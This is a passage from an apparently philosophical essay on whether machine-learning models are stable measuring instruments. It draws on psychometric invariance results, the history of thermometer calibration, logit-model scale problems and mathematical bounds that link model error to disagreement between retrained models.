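Žliobaitė describes an admissible realisation in two ways, which lead to different answers. The broader description admits a different instrument, model, training run or data sample, as long as the aim is to measure the same quantity, so both models clearly qualify. The narrower one requires the same stated training protocol, data source and objective, and lets realisations differ only in what predictive validation does not determine. Whether both models qualify under it depends on the protocol. Both follow a protocol that calls for combining the humidities with any two gas sensors that predict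 well, but only one follows a protocol that specifies the sensors.

Physical measurement supports the broader description. Thermometers can use the expansion of a liquid, electrical resistance or infrared radiation, and scientists expect them to agree because they are all meant to measure temperature. It seems fair to hold learned thermometers with different sensors to the same standard. But this comparison is of little use to a hospital or laboratory that only wants to know what will happen when it retrains its existing model. The random-seed experiments of D'Amour and colleagues are more relevant, but they mainly compared scores, and two models with equal scores can give different readings.

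A small gap in accuracy between two models is enough to make their disagreement depend on temperature, even before any shift. When a model is fitted by least squares, its predictions vary less than the true temperatures, because they stay closer to the average when the inputs are uninformative. On the training data, each additional degree of true temperature raises the prediction by *R*² degrees on average, where *R*² is the share of the variation in temperature that the model explains. If one model explains 95% and the other 93%, the difference between their predictions changes on average by 0.02 degrees per degree of true temperature, or 0.6 degrees over a range of 30.

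If the training errors were exactly equal, this straight-line trend would be zero in the training period, and any trend in the test period would have to come from the shift. Žliobaitė plots the disagreement only for the test period. The same plot for the training period would help separate an effect of the shift from a difference that already existed.

The choice of inputs raises a further doubt, because absolute and relative humidity together determine the temperature. Relative humidity is the amount of water vapour in the air divided by the most the air can hold, and that maximum depends on the temperature. Dividing absolute humidity by relative humidity therefore gives the maximum, and from it the temperature. Both models had both humidities as inputs, but a linear model can't divide one input by another. Each presumably used its gas sensors to compensate in part. More flexible models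 trained on the same columns might have learned this relation and agreed much better.

Žliobaitė distinguishes two possible causes of the disagreement, and a laboratory should respond to each differently. Sometimes the data can't determine the quantity, however many records the laboratory collects, because two different values would produce the same observations. The laboratory then needs new sensors or new experiments. In other cases the data do determine the quantity, but several mappings fit the training objective about equally well. A better class of models or a tighter objective may then be enough. She places her example in the second group, and the relation between the two humidities supports her. Her stability test detects the disagreement in either case but doesn't identify the cause.

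Žliobaitė's practical advice doesn't depend on the details of the example. She advises developers to deliberately train several admissible models, report both their accuracy and how much their readings disagree, and accept a modest loss of accuracy in exchange for better agreement. Random seeds are easier to vary than sensors, hospitals or training samples, but a measuring instrument is likely to undergo the harder changes in use. She also draws conclusions for interpretability, since an explanation of what a model measures is only as stable as the measurement.

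### Tests, traits and groups of people

Psychometricians face the question of contexts that Žliobaitė's formula leaves out. They give one test to several groups and ask whether a score means the same thing in each. The quantity of interest is a latent trait, which nobody observes directly, such as mathematical ability. There is also a criterion, an observable outcome that the test should predict, such as grades in the first year of college. Write *s* for the test score, *t* for the trait and *y* for the criterion. Measurement invariance requires

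P(*s* | *t*, group) = P(*s* | *t*),

so people with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. In psychometrics, predictive invariance requires

P(*y* | *s*, group) = P(*y* | *s*),

so people with the same score have the same chance of each outcome. This is stricter than the requirement that predictions be about equally good in each group, because one prediction equation has to be correct for every group at every score.

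The psychometrician Roger Millsap proved in 1997 that the two conditions are usually incompatible in the standard model with one trait. If the groups differ in their average level of the trait, a test that satisfies one condition will normally violate the other. The conditions look similar, though, and for a long time many psychologists treated them as variants of the same idea. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, trace the confusion to two mistakes. One is to treat the criterion as though it were the trait. The other is to assume that if the equation for predicting *y* from *s* is the same in two groups, the equation for predicting *s* from *y* must be the same too.

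### Why an unbiased test predicts unequally

The conflict follows from measurement error. Suppose an unbiased test gives a score equal to the trait plus random error, *s* = *t* + *e*, and the errors have the same spread in both groups. The trait has a variance of 1 in each group, with a mean of 0 in the lower group and *d* in the higher group. The reliability *r* is the share of score variance that comes from the trait, so an error variance of 0.25 gives *r* = 1/1.25 = 0.8.

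Now consider someone with a score of *s* from a group whose average is *μ*. With normally distributed traits and errors, the best estimate of this person's trait is

E(*t* | *s*) = *μ* + *r*(*s* − *μ*) = (1 − *r*)*μ* + *rs*.

The estimate lies between the score and the group's average. A score far above the average is probably due partly to luck, so the best estimate is lower than the score. If the test were perfectly reliable, the estimate would equal the score.

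Suppose the criterion rises by *g* for each unit of the trait, in the same way in both groups. Multiplying the estimate by *g* gives the expected criterion:

E(*y* | *s*) = *g*(1 − *r*)*μ* + *grs*.

The slope is *gr* in both groups, but the intercepts differ by *g*(1 − *r*)*d*. With *r* = 0.8, *g* = 1 and *d* = 1, the gap is 0.2. A person who scores 1 has an expected outcome of 0.8 in the lower group and 1.0 in the higher group, although the test measures ability the same way in both. A single equation for everyone would overpredict the outcome for members of the lower group and underpredict it for members of the higher group with the same score.

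Reilly (1973), in *A Note on Minority Group Test Bias Studies*, had already described an especially clear case, in which the criterion is a second version of the same test, with the same properties. This is about as fair as a prediction problem can be, yet the regression lines for the two groups still have equal slopes and unequal intercepts.

What would make the two equations equal? Add a constant *b* to the score of everyone in the higher group, so that *s* = *b* + *t* + *e* there. The best estimate for that group becomes (1 − *r*)*d* − *rb* + *rs*, and it matches the lower group's estimate, *rs*, when

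*b* = (1 − *r*)*d*/*r*.

In the example, *b* = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The test now predicts equally well for both groups at every score, but only because members of the higher group get a quarter of a point more than equally able members of the lower group. Borsboom and colleagues point out that a developer could therefore achieve predictive invariance by adding items biased against the group with the lower scores.

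Comparing average errors wouldn't show the developer that a test is biased. Suppose the groups are equally large, the developer uses one equation for everyone, and the criterion has no noise of its own. The mean squared error in each group is then about 0.208 with the unbiased test and 0.200 with the biased one. Each test looks equally accurate across groups, and a developer who chose the test with the smaller error would choose the biased one.

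The same formula applies outside psychology. For the thermometer that gave different readings for the same signal in January and July, the reliability is one half and the seasonal averages differ by 10 degrees.

McDonald (2011), in *Measuring Latent Quantities*, distinguishes measures of a latent variable from predictors of it. The raw score of an unbiased test is right on average among people with the same trait level, while the best prediction from that score is right on average among people with the same score. Training on squared error pushes a model towards predictions that are right on average for a given input, so the model can become a better predictor while becoming a worse measure.

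Millsap's result compares groups on a single fixed test, so it doesn't cover retraining. Two retrained models could agree perfectly in both groups and still share the bias of 0.25, or they could disagree in a population with no group differences. The result therefore can't support Žliobaitė's claim about realisations. It does add a separate reason for doubt about contexts. When the average of the quantity differs between contexts, a prediction equation that stays exactly the same can be a sign that the measurement has changed.

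### When both conditions can hold

The gap disappears if the groups have the same average trait (*d* = 0) and the same slope *gr*, or if the test is perfectly reliable (*r* = 1). If the trait had a variance of 2 in one group and 1 in the other, the reliabilities would be about 0.89 and 0.8, so the slopes would differ and the two lines would cross. *A Study of Statistical Power and Type I Errors* (Olivera Aguilar, 2010), in its account of Millsap's theorems, states the slope condition as a requirement that the trait have the same variance in both groups.

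A biased criterion can also hide the gap. If supervisors add 0.2 to the lower group's job performance ratings, then with the numbers above, an unbiased test predicts the ratings equally for both groups. The derivation assumes that the criterion, like the test, relates to the trait in the same way in both groups. An analyst who finds equal prediction equations can't tell from that alone whether the test is biased, the criterion is biased, or the groups have the same average.

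How much the conflict matters in practice depends mostly on reliability. These are the values for groups that differ by one unit, with *g* = 1:

| Reliability | Gap between the two prediction equations | Bias in the test that would remove the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, examines the special case in which the test score predicts the trait itself. He finds that even when a test is unbiased, two people from different groups with the same score can have different expected trait levels. If the test's reliability also differs between the groups, the size of this difference depends on the score. His example is a ten-item questionnaire on psychological resilience, scored from 0 to 40. People with more education had a higher average level of the trait, by about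 a third of a standard deviation, and a slightly lower reliability, 0.79 against 0.84. At the same score, people with more education had higher expected resilience than people with less education if the score was below 32.8, and lower expected resilience if it was above. The difference exceeded a fifth of a standard deviation, Sočan's tentative threshold for a notable bias, only at scores of 12 or lower.

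So the two invariances conflict in principle, but a good instrument can come close to satisfying both. Learned thermometers with precise sensors may do this. The conflict is a greater risk for models that infer a hidden quantity from weak signals, such as the severity of a disease from a few routine tests.

### Which condition matters

Borsboom and colleagues argue that measurement invariance is the better definition of an unbiased test. It concerns the trait at the time of testing, whereas predictive invariance depends on which criterion someone chooses and when they record it. The same test could count as unbiased when the criterion is grades after one year and biased when it is grades after four. They also consider it unreasonable to call a test unbiased when people of equal ability have different expected scores because of their group.

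Sočan considers a psychologist with a client, who sees the score but not the trait and so needs to know what the score implies about the trait. Practitioners do need to know this, and so does a doctor who reads a model's output. But the implication can change when the population changes, even if the instrument stays the same. Measurement invariance is the relevant condition for deciding whether an instrument still measures the same quantity. Someone who has to make a decision from the reading also needs to know about the population.

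The usual statistics for yes-or-no decisions change in the same way. Suppose the unbiased test with a reliability of 0.8 is used to accept people who score above 0, and people are suitable if their trait is above 0. In the group with an average of 0, the test accepts 85% of the suitable people and rejects 85% of the unsuitable ones. In the group with an average of 1, those figures are 93% and 78%. Borsboom and colleagues proved that differences in these directions arise when the groups have equal variances but different averages. *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2023) later corrected and generalised their results. A model's measured accuracy can therefore differ between hospitals even though the model measures the disease in the same way in both.

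Professional practice was slow to take up Millsap's result. *The Attack of the Psychometricians* (Borsboom, 2006) notes that the American testing standards of 1999, published two years after the proof, still described equal regression equations as a broadly accepted definition of the absence of bias. Borsboom also criticises well-known studies of group differences in intelligence for using equal prediction as evidence that the tests were unbiased. He argues that, under realistic conditions, equal prediction for groups with different average trait levels suggests bias.

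### What scores alone can reveal

With a single test and a single criterion, even unlimited data may not settle whether the test is biased. If the test in the example with *r* = 0.8, *g* = 1 and *d* = 1 favours the higher group by 0.1, the average scores are 0 and 1.1, with a variance of 1.25 in each group. An unbiased test would give the same averages, variances and relation between score and criterion if the groups really differed by 1.1, the trait had a variance of 1.1, the error had a variance of 0.15, and the criterion rose by 1/1.1 for each unit of the trait. If everything is normally distributed and the criterion's own noise makes up the remaining variance, the two cases produce the same distribution of data, so no sample is large enough to tell them apart.

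Millsap and Meredith (1992), in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias*, conclude that studies that rely strictly on observed measures generally can't diagnose bias or its absence. Olivera Aguilar shows how this affects a standard statistical test. She simulated groups whose traits differed by 0.3 and gave one group between 0.2 and 1.0 extra points on the test. Then she fitted a model that assumed no bias and checked how often its measure of fit led to rejection. With one test and one criterion, this happened in about 5% of samples, the false-alarm rate expected from an unbiased test. Increasing the sample size from 50 to 20,000 did not improve detection.

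A constant bonus changes a group's average score but not the spread or the correlations, so the fitted model can attribute the whole change to the trait and adjust its other estimates to match. A large bias was still detectable, because this adjustment often gave the test's random error an impossible negative variance. With a bonus of 0.5, this happened in 91% of samples of 50 and nearly all samples of 200. In the example with identical data, the error variance stays positive, and so doesn't reveal the bias, as long as the bias is below 0.25, the amount that makes the two prediction equations equal.

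The direction of the intercept gaps offers another partial check. Millsap's *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998) gives conditions under which intercepts differ without any bias in the test or the criterion. Under those conditions, Olivera Aguilar explains, the group with the higher average trait must have the higher intercept both when the analyst predicts the criterion from the test and when the analyst predicts the test from the criterion. In one of Millsap's datasets, of 68,766 examinees, the same group had the higher average on both measures but the higher intercept in only one of the two regressions, and the model without bias didn't fit. Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, since a small bias can also leave both gaps in the expected direction.

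Researchers can learn more by using several measures of the same trait. Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues analysed students who entered 176 American colleges between 2006 and 2008 in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study* (2019). They combined three parts of the SAT, a college admission test, with school grades, and used first-year college grades as the criterion. For the mathematics part, they rejected measurement invariance between Black and White students in 74.5% of the cohorts, and between Hispanic and White students in 29.9%. On average, Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower on the mathematics part than White students with the same standing on the common trait.

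They also corrected the prediction equations for measurement error, after which nearly a quarter of the statistically significant differences in intercepts were no longer significant. This would be expected if unreliable scores had produced some of the gaps, as in the derivation above, but a real gap can also lose significance when its estimate becomes less precise. The data thus show signs of both a biased part of the test and intercept gaps that needn't reflect bias.

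Even these conclusions depend on an assumption that the scores can't confirm. Culpepper and colleagues have to treat at least one measure as unbiased to put the groups on a common scale. If that measure favours one group, the analysis will misestimate the bias in the others. A constant error common to all the measures would look like a real difference in the trait between the groups.

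## The view that agreement between instruments is enough

Psychometricians have to trust at least one measure before they can look for bias in the others. The people who built the first thermometers wanted to know whether mercury, alcohol or air indicated temperature correctly, but they had no trusted measure to check against, because finding the correct temperature required a thermometer. Nineteenth-century physicists made progress by checking whether thermometers agreed with one another, and their success is the main support for the view that agreement is enough.

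On this view, an instrument's readings and the way people use them determine what it measures, and its inner workings matter only if they affect the readings. As temperature rises, the liquid in a mercury thermometer expands, the pressure in a gas thermometer increases, and the metal wire in a resistance thermometer conducts electricity less well. All three measure temperature because their readings agree, after calibration and within the limits of error. Žliobaitė describes physical instruments in much the same way, defining a quantity by its invariance across admissible realisations rather than by the construction of any particular instrument.

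### Choosing a thermometer without knowing the temperature

Suppose an instrument maker marks 0 where water freezes and 100 where it boils, then divides the tube evenly between the marks. Thermometers made this way with different liquids agree at 0 and 100 but disagree in between. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture slides on Hasok Chang's 2004 book of that name, gives an example in which an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26 when a mercury thermometer reads 50. The maker can't find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature without already knowing the temperatures.

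Scientists need reliable measurements to test a theory of a quantity, but they need a theory of the quantity to judge whether their measurements are reliable. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, calls this the problem of coordination.

Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid this circularity in 1772 by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating how warm the mixture should be. For a mixture that should have been at 40.0 degrees, on a scale where water boils at 80, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were warmer than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's theory implied that they were cooler.

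Some philosophers and physicists responded that there was no single correct answer to find. In 1927 Percy Bridgman proposed defining each quantity by the operation that measures it. Strictly, length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing an electromagnetic pulse would then be two quantities. But Tal notes that Bridgman allowed them to share a name as long as the results agreed within experimental error. The view that agreement is enough turns this concession into the main rule. Ernst Mach held that there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly until scientists choose a standard. Tal objects that accounts like Mach's neglect the experiments behind choices like the decision to base the temperature scale on air.

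### Regnault's test of comparability

The French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault published the experiments behind that decision in 1847. He asked for comparability, which in Chang's words means that thermometers of one type "must at least agree with each other in their readings", and didn't try to prove that any thermometer was correct. This demand is based on what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. If two mercury thermometers in the same bath show different temperatures, we can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the true temperature.

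Regnault first compared mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass. An air thermometer served as the common reference (all values are in °C):

| Air thermometer | Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Mercury in green glass | Mercury in Swedish glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 150.30 | 150.15 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 251.85 | 251.44 |
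| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | – | – |

The gap between crystal and ordinary glass grows from 0.6 degrees to 6.5, so the disagreement depends on temperature, as it does between the learned thermometers. Regnault then compared two air thermometers, one with air about three quarters as dense as the other's. Up to about 340 °C, their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees. He concluded that air was the only substance to trust above 100 °C.

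Passing this test didn't prove that air thermometers were right. When Regnault compared air with another gas, the readings differed by as much as 2.95 degrees at around 320 °C. Several types of thermometer might each have been self-consistent while disagreeing with the others, and Regnault could not then have used comparability to choose between them (NYU slides). Granados Mateo (2026), in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, adds that an experimenter can always think of one more condition to vary, so someone has to judge when the agreement is good enough to rely on. Physicists later connected gas thermometers to William Thomson's absolute temperature scale, which comes from the theory of heat engines. This gave them a theoretical reason to prefer gases, but Regnault had chosen air without it.

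Agreement between different mechanisms is more impressive. In 1837 Claude Pouillet wanted to measure the freezing point of mercury, where a mercury thermometer is useless. He used a thermocouple, which infers temperature from an electric current across a junction of two metals. He checked it against an air thermometer using a very cold paste, and it gave a freezing point of −40.5 °C. According to further NYU slides on Chang's book, six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of that value. Pouillet had no independent proof that any of these methods was reliable at such temperatures. He was confident because a gas, a liquid and an electric current gave nearly the same answer.

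### When numbers from a statistical model can't be compared

Fillmore-Patrick (2024), in *The Logit Model Measurement Problem*, makes comparability a necessary condition for any measurement, though she defines it a little differently from Regnault. She requires the numbers to preserve relations between the things measured, such as "taller than". Suppose people measure their height by counting how many times the nearest object fits between their head and their feet. If you get ten and I get nine, we don't know who is taller, because we may have used different objects. She argues that philosophers can accept this condition whether or not they think measurement depends on theory.

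She then argues that the logit model fails it. This model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a student answers a question correctly, and psychologists often use it to measure a hidden trait. They suppose that a continuous quantity *z* lies behind the answers,

*z* = *βx* + *ε*,

and that the answer is "yes" when *z* passes a threshold. Here *x* is a predictor, *β* its effect on the trait and *ε* an error. The data show only which side of the threshold each person is on, so they contain no unit for *z*. The model supplies one by setting the variance of the error to π²/3, or about 3.29, whatever the true variance *σ*² may be. The coefficient that it reports is therefore roughly

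*β* · √(3.29/*σ*²).

In her example, the trait has a variance of 10, of which *x* explains 5 and leaves 5 as error. The reported coefficient is then 0.81*β*. Adding a second predictor, uncorrelated with the first, that explains another 3 reduces the error variance to 2. The coefficient of *x* rises to 1.28*β*, although its effect on the trait hasn't changed. In an ordinary linear regression, the coefficient would have stayed the same. The true error variance is unknown, so nobody can tell from a single model how large its unit is. Fillmore-Patrick concludes that logit models, including the Rasch model that psychometricians use for ability tests, don't measure hidden traits.

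The premise is more convincing than the conclusion. A fitted model scores everyone in the same unit, so not knowing the unit doesn't by itself change their order. If two models are fitted to the same people, their coefficients can also help convert between the units. In the example, the ratio of the two coefficients of *x* is 1.58, so the unit has changed by that factor. This method fails if the new predictor is correlated with *x*. With two separate groups of people, it also requires the assumption that *x* affects the trait equally in both. Fillmore-Patrick leaves open whether psychometricians' existing checks of validity and reliability could answer her argument, and whether a logit model might measure a probability instead of a trait.

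Her argument does count against treating scores from separately fitted models as if they were on the same scale without further work. It applies to many learned classifiers, because their last step is a logistic regression. If a hospital trains a model to separate sick patients from healthy ones and reads its raw score as disease severity, adding a blood test to the inputs can stretch the scale even though the patients are no sicker.

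Philosophers have recently examined the problem of coordination in machine learning, for example in *Coordinating Machine Learning Models for Measurement* (Jensen and Stoll 2026). A learned thermometer's output is connected to temperature largely through its training labels, which came from an instrument that people already trusted. Where no trusted instrument exists, as with the severity of many diseases, the labels come from human judgement and the connection is weaker.

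### Why models that nobody uses might matter

A hospital that buys a model installs one set of weights and doesn't change it, so the same input always gives the same output. Why should it matter that training with a different random seed would have produced a different model, if no doctor will ever use that model?

Regnault's mercury thermometers make this objection stronger than it first appears. The thermometer in Choisy-le-Roi crystal read 360.5 when the air thermometer read 350, but its owner could still have used it with a table of corrections. The test ruled out mercury thermometers as a class from serving as the standard for high temperatures, though individual ones could still be useful.

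The answer depends on why people believe the reading. Suppose three models trained with different seeds score equally well on every test, but give one patient severities of 40, 52 and 61. The hospital happens to have installed the second. If its only reason for believing 52 is that the procedure is sound and the model passed its tests, the same reason supports 40 and 61. The patient has only one severity, and the reading depends on the seed as much as on the patient's condition, so the procedure can't justify confidence in 52.

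The hospital may have better grounds. If it has checked this model against a trusted reference, on patients like its own, the unused models no longer matter for those patients. So a single model can be a good instrument even if the procedure that produced it isn't stable. But the hospital has to repeat the check whenever the supplier retrains the model, and the check doesn't cover patients unlike those in it. There may also be no trusted reference, which is often why people wanted a learned instrument.

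*Machine Learning Based Measurement Models* offers a compromise from metrology, the study of measurement and its standards. It accepts that a learned model can be a valid part of a measurement, but includes the model's own uncertainty in the result. Suppose sensor noise contributes 0.6 degrees of uncertainty to a thermometer reading, and the model in use contributes another 0.8 degrees, estimated from the spread of retrained models around their average. If the two sources are independent, the total uncertainty is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0 degree.

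This works only if people treat the 0.8 as an error that repeated readings can't reduce. Averaging a hundred readings would shrink the contribution of the noise from 0.6 to 0.06, but the installed model would keep its own bias, so the total would fall only to about 0.8. A user who has one model and sees its repeated readings settle down could easily think the instrument more accurate than it is. Such users usually can't retrain the model to check. As Žliobaitė observes, scientists often adopt these systems without direct access to the training data, so developers need to report the spread.

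### Agreement on the wrong cue

Retrained models can also agree because they make the same mistake. The ten greenhouse thermometers that rely on humidity would agree with one another, and so would skin-lesion classifiers that all rely on surgical ink. If each thermometer's error has a shared part of about 2 degrees and an individual part of about 0.2 degrees, any two thermometers will typically differ by 0.2 × √2, or less than 0.3 degrees, although each is wrong by about 2 degrees. Training more models would improve the estimate of the individual part but give no information about the shared part.

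The labels are a likely source of shared error. Högberg (2026) argues that the "ground truth" in a machine-learning project is only one of many that its developers could have constructed. They choose where, when and whom to observe, which features to record, who defines the categories and who assigns the labels. If the doctors who labelled a set of scans habitually rated mild cases as healthy, every model trained on those labels may learn to do the same. A test on held-out scans labelled by the same doctors would count this mistake as correct. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) similarly argue that benchmark scores alone measure, at best, how well a model does on a particular dataset and learning problem, and that any larger scientific conclusion needs additional assumptions.

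Defenders of comparability can accept all of this, because they claim only that agreement is necessary. Regnault asked what thermometers must "at least" do, and Žliobaitė also concedes that agreement is not sufficient. For example, a blood test that gives every patient the same number produces results that agree perfectly, but it measures nothing.

That reply is easy for Žliobaitė but harder for anyone who holds that agreement is enough, because they have to say what it is enough for. The sensible answer is that the greenhouse thermometers all measure the same quantity, but that quantity is a mixture of heat and humidity. For it to count as temperature, they would also have to agree with mercury, gas and resistance thermometers, and in a hot, dry room they don't. The view is therefore defensible if the comparison includes every instrument that people use for temperature, in every condition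 where they use it. A comparison among copies of one model is much weaker evidence, because the copies share their data, their labels and usually their design. Pouillet's instruments had far less in common, so their agreement was less likely to come from a shared mistake.

### What happens inside the instrument

For outputs, this view and Žliobaitė's lead to the same test, which compares the readings of several admissible models. Under both views, the procedure hasn't yet measured a single quantity if the readings differ, but the models can arrive at matching readings in different ways.

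The disagreement is about claims that go beyond the readings. Suppose two networks return the same temperature for every record from the greenhouse. A researcher finds a direction inside the first that rises and falls with humidity, and reports that networks trained this way compute humidity before temperature. Someone who thinks agreement is enough has no reason to expect the same direction in the second network. Mercury and resistance thermometers both measure temperature, though only one kind contains mercury. On this view, the researcher's finding describes how one instrument works but adds nothing about what it measures.

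On Žliobaitė's view, the researcher's claim is a new claim about measurement and needs its own evidence. Her formal condition applies only to the temperature readings. But once the researcher uses the humidity direction to read off humidity, that direction becomes a second learned instrument, and other admissible networks should yield equivalent humidity readings. Žliobaitė argues that robustness alone can't support the claim that a learned feature corresponds to a stable, well-defined quantity. Agreement between the networks' outputs can't support it either, since the networks could agree on temperature without both containing anything equivalent to a humidity reading.

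Even people who care only about readings have a reason to study how instruments work, because the mechanisms determine where the instruments will stop agreeing. Mercury and alcohol thermometers can agree closely at room temperature, and no number of comparisons at that temperature would reveal that the mercury thermometer stops working near −40 °C. Someone who knows mercury's freezing point can predict this failure.

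## When accuracy under shift forces retrained models to give the same readings

Mercury and alcohol thermometers agree at room temperature because both are accurate there. If each is within half a degree of the true temperature, their readings can't differ by more than a degree. Likewise, the accuracy of retrained models under a shift limits how much they can disagree under it. Žliobaitė calls measurement stability "orthogonal" to the standard predictive criteria because she thinks they vary independently. They can when errors are moderate, but not when errors are close to zero.

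### How error limits disagreement

Let *T* be the true quantity, and let *f*₁ and *f*₂ be the readings of two models. Their errors are *r*₁ = *f*₁ − *T* and *r*₂ = *f*₂ − *T*. Subtracting one reading from the other cancels *T*, so the difference between the readings is *r*₁ − *r*₂. Now take some distribution of cases. Write *e*₁ and *e*₂ for the models' root-mean-square errors on it (the square roots of their average squared errors), and *D* for the root-mean-square difference between their readings. Then

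*D*² = *e*₁² + *e*₂² − 2E(*r*₁*r*₂).

The last term depends on how far the two errors go together. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E(*r*₁*r*₂) lies between −*e*₁*e*₂ and *e*₁*e*₂, which gives

|*e*₁ − *e*₂| ≤ *D* ≤ *e*₁ + *e*₂.

For two thermometers with errors of 0.5 degrees each, *D* is 0 if they always make the same error, about 0.7 if their errors are unrelated and average zero, and 1 if their errors are always opposite.

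The version for classifiers is simpler. When two classifiers label a case differently, at least one is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their error rates. If each mislabels 3% of cases, they disagree on at most 6%.

The derivation works for any distribution and assumes nothing about how the models were trained or which sensors they use. Two thermometers with almost no error in humid rooms must therefore agree there. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026) state a version of this bound for squared error in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, but say it will rarely apply because few problems allow near-perfect prediction.

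### Equal errors and different readings

Suppose the temperature has a mean *m* of 15 °C and a standard deviation of 8 °C. Model A reads *T* + 0.1(*T* − *m*), which overstates every departure from the mean by a tenth, and model B reads *T* − 0.1(*T* − *m*), which understates it by a tenth. Each has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 degrees. Their readings differ by 0.2(*T* − *m*), which has a root mean square of 1.6 degrees, the maximum under the bound. At 35 °C, which is 20 degrees above the mean, A reads 37 and B reads 33. If temperatures follow a normal distribution, only about 0.6% of them are this high, so the four-degree gap has little effect on the averages.

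Do A and B measure the same quantity? That depends on the conversions we allow. Both readings are linear in the temperature, so one formula converts A's readings into B's:

*B* = 15 + (0.9/1.1)(*A* − 15).

The models are equivalent if we allow any change of zero and unit, as for an interval scale, because refitting the scale removes the gap between them. They aren't equivalent if both have to give readings in degrees Celsius, and this stricter standard is the right one for users who will replace one model with the other without recalibrating.

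Refitting also fails if the formula changes with the context. If both models adjust to the seasonal average, which is 15 °C in spring and 25 °C in summer, the summer formula has 25 wherever the spring formula has 15. A user who kept the spring formula in summer would get every converted reading wrong by 1.8 degrees.

A developer could have found the problem by testing either model under shift, without comparing the two. In a heat wave averaging 35 °C with the same spread, two models that still used *m* = 15 would each have an error of about 2.2 degrees instead of 0.8. This supports people who trust robustness, provided they test in the conditions where the models diverge.

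### How disagreement gets past a good test result

Models can pass their tests and still disagree for four reasons: their errors may be sizeable, averages may hide rare cases, some contexts may go untested, and the labels may be only a proxy for the quantity.

Many useful models have sizeable errors. A diagnostic classifier that misclassifies 15% of patients might be good enough for screening, but two such classifiers could disagree on up to 30% of patients if they misclassify different ones. The two linear models in the air-quality study could also disagree because their errors were sizeable.

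The bound is weaker for rare cases. If a group makes up a share *p* of all cases, a model with an overall error of *e* can have a root-mean-square error as large as *e*/√*p* in that group. A model with an overall error of 0.8 degrees could therefore have an error of 8 degrees in a group that makes up 1% of the cases, and two such models could be 16 degrees apart there. Two classifiers with error rates of 3% could disagree about every member of a group that makes up 6% of the population.

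*CaveBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about physical events, reports two training runs of a language model that differed only in the seed. Both runs scored 14.5% on problems with six events, but on problems with four events they scored 35.0% and 41.5%, a difference of 13 answers out of 200. With another training method, two runs tied at 57.2% overall but differed by up to two points at particular problem lengths. Two points is only about four answers, so this is weaker evidence of a real difference, but it shows how opposite differences cancel in a pooled score.

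The bound covers one distribution at a time, so small errors in dry rooms place no limit on disagreement in humid ones.

The bound also holds when we measure error against proxy labels instead of the true quantity, so two models that closely match biased labels will agree with each other and share the bias. Random noise in the labels makes the models look less accurate than they are. Suppose the labels carry independent noise of 1 degree and each model's measured error is 1.1 degrees. Those errors would allow the models to disagree by up to 2.2 degrees, but each model is only √(1.1² − 1²) = 0.46 degrees from the truth, so the real limit is 0.92 degrees.

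### Agreement between inaccurate models

Models can also be forced to agree when neither is accurate. Eaton and colleagues compare two models with a third that nobody needs to build, whose reading is the average of theirs. If *ē* is its root-mean-square error, then

*D*² = 2(*e*₁² + *e*₂² − 2*ē*²).

In the example above, the average of A and B equals the true temperature, so *ē* is zero and *D*² = 2(0.64 + 0.64) = 2.56, which is 1.6². The identity means that averaging two models that disagree gives a squared error lower than the average of their squared errors, so disagreement is always a sign of possible improvement. If no available model could do much better than these two, they must already agree.

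"Available" has to include the average itself. The average of two linear models with the same inputs is another linear model with those inputs. For neural networks, the average of two networks of size *n* is a network of size 2*n*, so the bound depends on how much a network of twice the size could improve:

*D*² ≤ 4(*R*ₙ − *R*₂ₙ + *ε*),

where *R*ₙ is the lowest mean squared error that any network of size *n* can reach and *ε* is how far the two models fall short of it. If *R*ₙ is 1.00 and *R*₂ₙ is 0.98, two of the best networks of size *n* differ by at most 0.28. Each has an error of 1, so the bound based on their errors alone would allow a difference of 2.

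This result is useful for retraining, but it assumes that training finds nearly the best network of its size. It also covers only the distribution on which the networks are nearly the best. After a shift, another network of the same size may do much better than either of them, in which case the two can diverge without violating the bound. Making networks larger is not always a practical remedy. Eaton and colleagues report that the error of large networks typically falls as a power of their size, with an exponent between 0.05 and 0.5. At 0.5, halving the bound on *D*² takes a network four times as large, but at 0.05 it takes one about a million times as large.

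Agreement of this kind is not evidence of accuracy. Eaton and colleagues imagine combining models drawn from a pool in which almost all are useless and one is perfect. Adding models hardly reduces the error until the combination is large enough that it probably includes the perfect one. Two people who separately build smaller combinations will therefore get nearly the same wrong predictions.

### Using disagreement to estimate error

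Engineers need labels to measure a model's error but not to measure how often two models disagree, so a reliable link between error and disagreement would let them check a model in a new setting without labelling anything. For two classifiers with the same error rate *ε*, the bound allows disagreement from 0 to 2*ε*. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that disagreement was usually close to *ε* for pairs of image classifiers trained on the same data with different random seeds. They call this relation the generalisation disagreement equality. In one set of 100 networks that differed only in their starting values, the average error was 33.7% and the average disagreement was 30.7%.

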